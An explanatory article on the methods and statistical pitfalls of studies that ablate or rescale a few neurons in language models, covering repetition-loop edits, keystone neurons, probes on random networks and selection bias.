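# Methodological flaws in studies that intervene on a few neurons of a language model

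## How a neuron-intervention study works

In a neuron-intervention study, researchers select a few neurons in a trained language model and change what they contribute while the model runs. Neurons are the network's internal units, and the researchers record how changing them alters the model's output. The method belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. It is attractive partly because, if a handful of neurons produced false answers or endless repetition, an engineer could monitor them or switch them off without retraining the model. Published studies now claim to have found small groups of neurons behind grammar, emotion, hallucination, repetition and storytelling. Researchers disagree about whether the reported effects hold up on fresh data and in other models, whether comparable neurons would produce the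 same effects, and whether the effects show where in the network a behaviour arises.

### Neurons and the feed-forward layer

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At each token the model holds a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to this vector (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

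Write $x$ for the vector that enters the feed-forward block. The block's output is

$$y=\sum_j a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=f(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Training fixes two vectors for it, the input weights $w_j$ and the output direction $v_j$. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. The activation $a_j$ is a single number that depends on the text and sets how much of $v_j$ the neuron adds to the running state. For example, the neuron adds three times $v_j$ when its activation is 3 and nothing when it is 0. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives this form for GPT-2, an older model. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the gated version used in many newer models, where the activation is the product $f(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$, with two sets of input weights instead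 of one, and the sum over neurons is unchanged.

Multiplying a neuron's activation $a_j$ by some factor has the same effect as multiplying its output vector $v_j$ by that factor, so researchers can either scale the activation while the model runs or change the model's weights permanently. A neuron with a high activation may still add little to the layer's output, because $v_j$ may be short. Gao and colleagues therefore score a neuron by the length of its contribution divided by the length of the whole layer's output, $\lVert a_j v_j\rVert/\lVert y\rVert$.

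Papers define "neuron" differently. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition above, which gives 348,160 neurons for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts every row or column of every weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, which gives 1,245,184 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Other papers use the word for the coordinates of a layer's output. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject–verb agreement, the sets they found among hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller than those among output coordinates. They attribute this to $f$ acting on each activation separately, which encourages training to give single activations a distinct role.

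### The steps of a study

Most studies follow a similar procedure, and *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It examines Gemma 4, a family of open models that gets stuck on long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model tested gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

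A study starts with text that shows the behaviour and text that does not. Lazaridis and colleagues took one looping generation per model and compared the stretch before the loop with the loop itself. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ only in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A closer match between the two sides is better, because any other difference between them, such as topic, length or word frequency, will also show up in the scores.

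Next, researchers score every neuron. The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two kinds of text. It takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

A sparse probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that the researcher trains on all the neurons' activations at once to predict whether the behaviour is present. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, on the weights $\theta_j$ that the classifier gives the neurons. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the researcher selects the neurons whose weights are not zero. When several neurons rise and fall together, this method tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, more or less arbitrarily.

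Gradient-based scores bring in the output. Lazaridis and colleagues used

$$\Delta_j=-\sum_p a_j(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a_j(p)},$$

where $t$ is the token that continues the loop and $p$ runs over positions in the text. The derivative is the slope of the log-probability as the activation changes; multiplied by the distance from the present activation down to zero, it estimates what switching the neuron off would do. A negative score means that the loop token would become less likely, so the neuron promotes the loop. The estimate assumes a straight line, and a network is not straight. A refinement named integrated gradients averages the slope over several points along the way. Lazaridis and colleagues treated the scores as a source of candidates only, and tested the leading ones by actually editing the model.

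Then comes the cut. The researcher keeps the top few, the target neurons, and "few" is elastic: the final edits to Gemma 4 used two neurons in the smallest model, three in the next and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter one. (A fourth model has a different internal design, and there the edit masked larger components.)

The intervention replaces $a_jv_j$ with $\alpha a_jv_j$. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the neuron's contribution, which is the most common kind of ablation. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the contribution, values above 1 amplify it, and negative values invert its sign, so that a push towards a loop becomes a push away from one. Some researchers prefer mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over a body of text, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that neuron in normal use. The intervention changes the running state by $(\alpha-1)a_jv_j$,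 and the dose is the length of that change relative to the running state. Inversion at $\alpha=-1$ is therefore twice the dose of zeroing. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, zeroing the three strongest loop-promoting neurons of one layer cut loops from 13 in 128 generations to 4, while inverting a single neuron cut them to none. Those 128 generations were the selection set, the data on which the researchers chose the edit.

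Studies also choose which token positions to intervene on. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* reports ablation at every token except the first, whereas *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotion in generated text, zeroed neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

The last step is to measure the behaviour, which requires a rule for what counts as an instance of it. Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a program that flags a loop when a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens repeats at least three times at the end of the text, or when four list entries in a row are identical. A blinded human check of 81 outputs found that about 88 per cent of flagged texts really looped and that the program caught about 82 per cent of the loops. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* instead measured how much of the model's running state points along a previously identified "emotion direction". This internal measure is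 further removed from what a user would see.

Researchers also run general benchmarks, because an edit that wrecks the model stops the loops too. Lazaridis and colleagues tested instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and school mathematics. Inverting one neuron removed every loop but lowered the score on the worst-affected benchmark by about 2.6 percentage points. They then weakened the inversion slightly and amplified a second neuron, which reduced the largest drop to 0.74 points.

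### Detection, control and localization

A neuron-intervention study can make three kinds of claim, and papers often conflate them. A detection claim is that the neurons' activations predict a behaviour of the model. A control claim is that changing the neurons changes the behaviour. A localization claim is that these neurons produce the behaviour and that others would not do so equally well.

In a hypothetical case, a model drafts replies for a shop's customer service, and 60 of 100 test replies contain a needless apology. Neuron A is highly active in nearly all of those 60 and in almost none of the other 40, so the detection claim holds. The researcher sets A to zero, and 60 replies still contain an apology. A responds to angry wording in the customer's message, but angry messages lead to apologies by some other path through the network, so A predicts apologies without causing them.

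Neuron B does better. Setting it to zero reduces apologies from 60 to 35, and the drop reappears on new messages, so the claim that B controls apologies holds. As a matched random control, the researcher draws twenty other neurons at random from those in B's layer with similar activations and output lengths, and zeroes each in turn. Nine of the twenty also reduce apologies to about 35. Perhaps any disturbance of that size in that layer makes the replies terser, and apologies are the first thing dropped. B still controls the behaviour in the sense that an engineer could use it to reduce apologies. But "neuron B" is the wrong answer to where apologies come from, or at least no better an answer than any of the other nine neurons.

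Both gaps occur in real networks. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the information neurons encode differs from the information a model uses, as with neuron A. Cavus and colleagues re-tested the neurons that Gao and colleagues had tied to hallucination. They confirmed detection and modest control, but found no unique set of neurons responsible for them. Control can also occur without detection. A neuron with the same high activation on every text predicts nothing, but removing it may still ruin the output.

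### What "small sample" can mean

Critics often object that a neuron study uses a small sample. This objection can mean at least five things, which affect the study's conclusions differently.

Intervening on only a few neurons doesn't in itself weaken a study. The neurons are the treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial, and a large effect from three of them is more surprising than the same effect from three thousand. Using only a few prompts is a more serious problem because it limits the range of requests the result applies to. Eight list-making prompts can support a claim about list-making at most, and perhaps only about those eight lists.

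A model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. The generation seed is the number that determines these draws. With eight seeds per prompt, as in the Gemma 4 study, a single chance result shifts a prompt's loop rate by 12.5 percentage points. More seeds make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they don't make up for testing too few prompts, even when the total number of generations is large.

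A study of one model supports conclusions only about that model. A claim about "Gemma" or "Llama" needs several sizes and versions, and a claim about language models in general needs several families. A single training run is also a small sample, and the easiest kind to overlook. The training seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. If developers train the same design again with another seed, there is no reason to expect neuron 3513 of layer 10 to do what it did before. Some other neuron might do it, or a hundred neurons might do it together. Finding out requires several training runs, and developers of large models seldom release more than one.

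More data of any of these kinds will not establish localization, which depends on interventions on other neurons.

### p-values, confidence intervals and paired tests

Even if an edit had no effect, loop counts before and after it would differ somewhat by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the edit has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the edit has no effect, and even a tiny effect can produce a very low p-value if there are enough data.

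A confidence interval is often more informative, since it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. One common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new data set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recomputes the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. For the second-smallest Gemma 4 model, on a held-out set (prompts and seeds not used to choose the edit), loops fell from 18 in 96 generations to 2, a reduction of 16.7 percentage points with an interval from 8.3 to 25.0. This calculation treats the 96 generations as independent, but they came from only six prompts. When Lazaridis and colleagues redrew whole prompts and then seeds within them, the interval for each individual model included zero.

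McNemar's test suits experiments that run every prompt and seed twice, with and without the intervention. It uses only the pairs in which the two runs came out differently. If the intervention did nothing, changes for the better and for the worse should be about equally common, like heads and tails. On held-out data, the one-neuron edit resolved five loops and introduced three new ones, reducing the total from six to four. A fair coin tossed eight times splits 5–3 or more unevenly in 186 of the 256 possible sequences, so $p=0.727$ and the net improvement could easily be due to chance.

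### From linguistic properties to behaviours

Early work on ranking the neurons of language systems used older networks. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers later displaced, and used "neuron" for any dimension of the hidden vector. They trained a probe to predict properties such as part of speech, ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, and found individual neurons that tracked month names, negation or position in the sentence. A separate ranking favoured neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models. Zeroing the top 50 of those lowered a translation system's BLEU, a 100-point score of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues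 (2020) added a random group to the comparison. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, an early transformer, the probe scored 96.0 per cent with all neurons, 90.2 with only the top fifth, 28.5 with a random fifth and 16.9 with the bottom fifth. On a harder syntactic task, the ranking helped very little, as the top fifth scored 75.1 and a random fifth 71.1. These percentages measure the probe's accuracy; Durrani and colleagues did not test what BERT itself would do without the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov also objected that researchers were evaluating a ranking with the same probe that had produced it.

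Later work examined the hidden units of transformers and the models' output, first with "knowledge neurons" for single facts and then with neurons for whole behaviours. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes 5,228 grammar neurons out of 458,752. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2 per cent of the time, against 3.6 per cent for equally many random neurons in the same layers. The emotion study had come out a month earlier, and the studies of hallucination, repetition and narrative followed within a year. Over the same months, other groups found tiny sets of units whose removal destroys nearly all of a model's abilities. Ji and colleagues used just four prompts to select 90 units (they define the term broadly) in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and zeroing them reduced its scores to zero on general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual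 problems and programming. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a 72-billion-parameter model after the loss of three units, also broadly defined. In a study that measured only grammar, such a unit would appear to be a grammar neuron.

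## Three views of what such studies show

When Ji and colleagues zeroed 90 units in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, its benchmark scores fell to zero. Researchers can disagree about what even an effect this large shows. Many who run such studies treat an intervention as direct causal evidence. Statistical critics suspect that many interpretability findings are artifacts of how researchers search for and test them. Some of these critics also think that even a flawless experiment can be consistent with several incompatible explanations.

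### Interventions as causal evidence

An intervention can separate cause from correlation because the researcher changes the activation and leaves the rest of the model alone. Language models suit this method unusually well because a researcher can run the same prompt with the same generation seed twice, with and without the edit, and attribute any difference between the two texts to the edit. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Arora and colleagues describe interventions as the field's way of establishing causal links between a model's internals and its behaviour. Critics accept that interventions can do this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that criticises current practice on statistical grounds, treats the effect of a fully specified intervention on a fully specified model as a quantity with one correct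 value.

One clear case is also enough to prove that something exists. A single counterexample, even an atypical neuron, refutes the claim that no single neuron in a large model matters to its answers. Arora and colleagues supply a candidate. They gave 50 two-step questions to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. They then picked a neuron in layer 23 that responds to statements about state capitals and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's most probable answer from the capital to the state.

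They also rescaled six small groups of neurons on the Dallas question, choosing one factor between −4 and 4 for each group. Five of the six groups changed the top answer, and the new answers made sense. When they suppressed two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such an answer, so this is better evidence than a drop in a score.

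Still, an existence proof only supports claims about some cases. Here it shows that some neuron in this model can redirect some answers about capitals. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, or whether a neighbouring neuron in layer 23 would have the same effect.

Defenders of neuron studies have another argument, which concerns the choice of unit. Much recent interpretability work uses sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

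$$x=\sum_k f_k d_k+\varepsilon.$$

The $d_k$ are the learned directions, the $f_k$ measure how strongly each one is present, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that the dictionary fails to capture. The remainder can carry part of the model's computation, and nobody knows how to interpret it. Neurons leave no remainder, because the feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of their contributions.

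The usual objection was that a behaviour involves far too many neurons for this exactness to be of use. Arora and colleagues tested the objection on subject–verb agreement. They kept the highest-scoring neurons at their natural activations, set all the others to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

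Here $m$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the kept neurons active, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged out. A ratio of 1 means the kept neurons are sufficient. In the reverse test, averaging out only the kept neurons should bring the ratio to 0. With about 200 neurons, both tests gave nearly perfect results on 40 sentence pairs per task that were not used to select the neurons. Sets of autoencoder features had to be about as large to do as well.

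The neuron is therefore a legitimate unit of analysis. But the fact that neurons' contributions add up exactly doesn't show that each neuron has a meaning a person could state, even if each is a real part of the computation. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Finally, a very large effect can be detected with few samples. The intact Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 71.3 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic and professional subjects. If an edit did nothing, the chance that the model would get five randomly drawn questions wrong in a row would be $0.287^5$, or about 1 in 500, so five questions would be enough to detect such a loss. Telling a drop of two percentage points from chance would take thousands of questions if the intact and edited models answered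 different ones. However, these calculations cover only the chance involved in drawing questions, and don't show whether the effect would occur in other models.

### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues have the most impressive case for this view. They looked for units that a model relies on regardless of the task, and called them keystone neurons. They selected these units using four prompts: an exam question about file systems, a geometry problem, a request for a short Python function and a word problem in Chinese about chocolates. The model wrote a full answer to each prompt. For each answer, they averaged the size of every unit's activation over the tokens and selected the most active fraction of units in each weight matrix. They kept only the units selected on all four prompts.

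They then zeroed a growing share of the ranked units and measured the model's accuracy on four benchmarks, one for each kind of prompt: MMLU, MATH500 (competition mathematics), EvalPlus (programming) and MGSM (school mathematics in several languages). They report the final effect on the same benchmarks. This overlap may exaggerate how small the set can be, but it can hardly explain the collapse itself.

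The study covers 19 models from five developers, and the four scores fell to exactly zero in all of them. The sets ranged from 22 units in Llama 3.2 1B to 11,483 in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and never exceeded 0.25 per cent of a model's units. When Ji and colleagues repeated the selection with five separate groups of four prompts, they got nearly the same units. They measured the overlap between each pair of sets by dividing the number of units in both by the number in either, and each model's average overlap was between 73.77 and 97.41 per cent. All five groups used the same four formats, so the figures show that the wording hardly matters, but not whether the same units would be selected for other kinds of task.

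They compared the keystone units with several alternative sets of the same size. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two models on which they ran the most complete set of controls.

| Units zeroed | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, MMLU | Qwen, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Keystone units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random units | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
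| Random units within one type of weight matrix (range over six types) | 70.2–71.8 | 45.0–49.8 | 74.0–79.5 | 62.8–76.4 |
| Units with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |

Zeroing random units has little effect here, wherever they are in the model. In Llama, the researchers had to zero 144,064 random units, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set, before all four scores reached zero. Weight size is a more serious alternative explanation. In Qwen, zeroing the units with the largest weights removed two fifths of the MMLU score and most of the mathematics score, so large weights may account for part of the effect in that model, though not all of it.

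Ji and colleagues also addressed the objection that zero is an unnatural value. When they held each keystone unit in Llama at its own average activation instead, the scores were still zero. In two Qwen2.5 models, even modestly scaling the keystone units up or down sharply lowered performance, while the same rescaling of random units made little difference.

### Lost ability or unreadable answers

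Ji and colleagues conclude that a model without its keystone neurons loses all its capabilities, but lost knowledge alone would not explain the scores of zero on MMLU. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but still picked a letter would get about 25 per cent right, and a model that was reliably wrong would need to know the right answers to avoid them. More likely, the model stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The MMLU prompts in the study's appendix require the answer "strictly in this single line format", and the mathematics prompts require the result in a box. A model might fail to follow these formats and still have the knowledge being tested.

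The experiment that removed growing numbers of random units supports the same conclusion. Llama's MMLU score was 21.4 per cent, close to guessing, with 43,136 units removed. It fell to 4.4 per cent at 100,800 units and to zero at 144,064. Losing facts lowers a model's score only to the level of guessing, so scores this low mean that the model had stopped naming a letter at all on many questions.

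Perplexity offers a way to check, because it needs no formatted answer. It measures how well a model predicts existing text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the keystone units raised perplexity on ordinary web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, and zeroing the same number of random units raised it to 17.2. The intact Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family, has a perplexity of 30.0 on this text and answers 53 per cent of MMLU correctly. The edited 8B model scores zero on MMLU even though it predicts web text better than the 0.6B model, so it has not lost its ability to model language.

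(The same model has another oddity. With 126 random units zeroed, its MATH500 score fell from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent, and nobody would call those 126 units the seat of mathematics.)

Besides formatting, another possible explanation is that small errors can build up as the model writes an answer, because it continues from its own words. Perplexity measurements wouldn't capture this, since the model always continues from genuine text. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably settle the question, but Ji and colleagues print none from the edited models. Another test would compare the probabilities that the edited model gives to the letters A, B, C and D directly after the question. If the right letter had the highest probability more than a quarter of the time, some knowledge would have survived.

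Qwen3-8B is also the mildest case. Most of the other models became far worse at prediction. Perplexity on web text rose from 11.8 to 522 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.4 to 18,824 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, and a bad answer format can't explain increases this large.

It also cannot explain a result that *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After a question about the capital of France, the probability of the word "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical unit masked, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three, at which point "Paris" ranked 30,698th among the possible tokens.

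Yet in some collapses the model produces no text at all. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) covers models that answer questions about images. After five neurons were ablated, LLaVA-1.5-7b produced only the end-of-text token. It therefore wrote no captions, and the score for how well its captions matched the images was undefined.

The keystone study therefore provides very good evidence of control, in the sense that these units affect the output far more than random ones do. Benchmark scores of zero are not enough to show that a model "loses all capabilities", and for Qwen3-8B that claim is probably false.

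### Findings as statistical artifacts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title and its argument from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations to a statistically significant degree.

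The error was a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty irrelevant cubes passes by chance. Likewise, if none of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B had anything to do with a behaviour, about 17,400 would still show a statistically significant correlation with it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to roughly $1.4\times10^{-7}$.

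The position paper also treats other problems in neuroscience as warnings. Common statistical procedures produced too many false positives. Different teams got different results from the same data and the same question. Researchers also reported spuriously large correlations between brain and behaviour because they picked the brain regions that correlated best and then measured the correlation on the same data. Psychology had a replication crisis after questionable research practices filled its literature with false positives. Psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests and pre-registration, where researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes similar habits for interpretability.

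Its equivalent of the salmon is an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the internal vectors over each sentence. They then looked at the main directions along which these averages varied in each layer. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at $p<0.05$. The researchers deliberately applied no statistical correction, and they don't expect these correlations to survive one.

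They also trained a simple probe on each layer of the random network, and the probes predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences they had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove that result, because it isn't luck. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so some information about which words occurred reaches every layer. A probe can then learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

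The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with untrained ones instead of with guessing. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $T$ is the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the result for random copy $b$. With 100 copies the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.01. On sentiment, probes of every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes of the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

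In a third test, probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The last layers of a small trained model passed comfortably, although its raw word vectors already contained much of the geographic information. The test is evidently not too strict to pass.

The position paper sorts errors in interpretability findings into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in neuron studies.

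- **Estimation error** is noise from limited data, seeds and settings, including missing corrections for multiple tests. The loops that fell from six to four in Gemma 4 could be an instance.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as when a researcher insists on three neurons for a behaviour that takes a thousand.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
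- **A mismatch of claim and measure** occurs when the measured quantity is not the one that the claim is about. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the information, and a score of zero on an exam with a strict answer format doesn't show that knowledge is gone.

The random-BERT demonstration concerns correlations and probes, so it bears on detection claims and on how researchers choose their neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites studies in which causal methods returned plausible explanations for random networks. The objection has most force against effects of a few percentage points, found by searching through hundreds of thousands of neurons and many possible edits. It has less force against large effects, because an untrained network can't lose an ability it never had, and a fall from 71 per cent to zero would remain significant after any correction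 for multiple tests. The paper shows how false findings arise, but doesn't count how many published findings are false.

One reply is that each of these failures belongs to a particular method and that better methods will fix it. The paper answers that the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. Another reply is that an edit that works is useful whatever the explanation. The paper insists only that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison and a margin of error, which seems hard to dispute. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and several of its comparisons require only a single run of the model.

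### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false positives a low bar. It describes a deeper problem, non-identifiability, which would remain even if every study had fresh data, good controls and tight confidence intervals. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Two teams may therefore find different sets of neurons that are each sufficient for it, and both may have measured correctly, so testing more prompts would make them more certain without resolving the difference.

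The size of an intervention's effect has one correct value, but a large effect does not show that the mechanism is located in the neurons that produced it. The recommended response is to report all the explanations that fit the results, not just the one the method returned. Preferring simple explanations helps in some cases, but two explanations can be equally simple. People who believe that a network runs one true algorithm can keep that belief, but they need experiments that can distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

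### Where the views part

Those who trust large effects expect them to persist on data that played no part in choosing the neurons, and some evidence supports this. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a search that used one 30-token passage and stopped once masking had raised perplexity on it tenfold. Masking the five units it found in Llama 3 8B raised perplexity on two separate collections of text from between 10 and 15 to over a million. Critics expect smaller effects to shrink on new data, as the effect of the one-neuron edit to Gemma 4 did.

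Whether comparable neurons would have the same effect depends on what counts as comparable. The random units in the keystone study match the keystone units in number and, in some runs, in the type of weight matrix. They don't match in activation, because Ji and colleagues selected the keystone units for their high activation, so zeroing those units is probably a larger intervention.

*Does the finding hold in other models?* The evidence is mixed. Collapse in all nineteen of nineteen cases suggests a general fact about transformers, but InstructBLIP, which also answers questions about images, lost at least 1,200 neurons before it collapsed in the way that LLaVA did after losing five. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) retested the claim that a few individual weights are critical to a whole model. The claim held in OLMo, an open family of models, but zeroing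 the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. The paper attributes the difference partly to the selection rule, because a large weight is not necessarily a critical one.

*Does a successful intervention show where a behaviour is located?* This matters to a researcher who writes that a model has "hallucination neurons" or "grammar neurons", but not to an engineer who wants fewer loops from one model. Defenders of interventions have the most to prove on this question, because their existence argument shows that the neurons can control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is located in them.

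## Does the effect survive on data not used to choose the neurons?

Suppose a researcher tries many edits to stop repetition loops, keeps the one that leaves the fewest loops, and reports how many remain. The researcher has then used the same measurement to pick the edit and to show that it works. This selection on the outcome exaggerates effects even when the researcher is honest and every reported number is correct.

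### How selection inflates an effect

A measured effect is the true effect plus an error, which arises because the researcher has only so many prompts and generations. For edit $i$,

$$\hat e_i=e_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

The edit with the largest measured effect usually ranks first partly because its true effect is large and partly because measurement error inflated the result. The errors average about zero across all the edits, but picking the top one favors an error that inflates the effect. Fresh data bring a new error that played no part in the choice, so the measured effect usually shrinks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

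Suppose a model loops in 10 per cent of its generations, and a researcher tests an edit that does nothing. The chance of seeing no loops in 64 independent generations is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.0012. If the researcher tried only this edit, seeing no loops would be strong evidence that it works. But if the researcher tries 1,000 such edits, about one will show no loops by chance, and the researcher will keep that one. With that edit, the model will still loop in about six of the next 64 generations.

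Picking the edit with the best result can also exaggerate the effect of edits that work. Suppose each of twenty edits halves the loop rate, from 10 to 5 per cent. The probability that a given edit shows no loops in 64 generations is $0.95^{64}$, about 0.04, and the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 53 per cent. The researcher would then report that this edit eliminates loops, although it only halves their rate.

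A search over single neurons is far larger. Gemma 4 E4B, the second-smallest model in the repetition-loop study, has 430,080 feed-forward neurons. Suppose that none of them affects the behaviour, that their measured effects are independent, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. Divide each effect by its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. The largest of $n$ such values has an expected size of roughly

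$$\sqrt{2\ln n}-\frac{\ln\ln n+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}+\frac{0.577}{\sqrt{2\ln n}},$$

which is about 4.7 for $n=430{,}080$. A neuron picked in advance would show an effect that large by luck about once in 770,000 tries, yet here it is the ordinary size of the winner.

Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the expected maximum. If the measured effects of every pair of neurons had a correlation of $\rho$, it would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, to 3.3 standard errors at $\rho=0.5$. If the neurons instead moved together in 1,000 tight groups, the search would amount to 1,000 tests and the expected maximum would be 3.2 standard errors. In both cases, the neuron with the largest measured effect still looks highly significant. Correlation also produces false positives in clusters. When one neuron in a group passes by chance, the others pass too, and their results seem to confirm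 one another.

### Other choices that select

Researchers choose more than the neurons. For Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits at every layer from 8 to 20 and varied the operation (zeroing, weakening, amplifying or inverting), its strength and the number of neurons. Each combination is another chance for a lucky result. Tuning a threshold can be the same kind of selection, as when researchers adjusted one until two to five "knowledge neurons" per fact remained.

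In the search on the 31-billion-parameter model, the best methods differed by only one loop. The unedited model looped in 13 of 64 generations. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons on two prompts, one about the television series *Firefly* and one about *The Wire*, and compared several ways of combining the rankings. Two of the combined rankings each left one loop, while taking neurons separately from each list left none. The team kept the last method and concluded that different prompts call for different neurons. A difference of one loop can't support that conclusion. Their better evidence is that neurons ranked highly on both prompts did badly, leaving 9 to 11 loops, although those sets were also much smaller.

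Choosing prompts on which the model fails inflates the baseline failure rate. All four Gemma models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, the unedited E2B looped in 6 of 64 generations on the selection set and in none of 48 on the held-out set. A researcher who compared the edited model's held-out score with the selection-set baseline would have credited the edit with a drop in looping that happened without it. Lazaridis and colleagues avoided this by running the unedited model again on the held-out prompts.

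Researchers also choose the rule for counting loops. On 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the study's own detector flagged 74 and the detector from Liquid AI's Antidoom project flagged 181, but only 71 outputs were flagged by both. In the blinded human check mentioned earlier, the Antidoom detector's flags were correct more often (96 per cent against 88), but it caught fewer of the loops that people saw (59 per cent against 82). A researcher could defend using either detector, but trying both and reporting the more favourable result is a form of selection.

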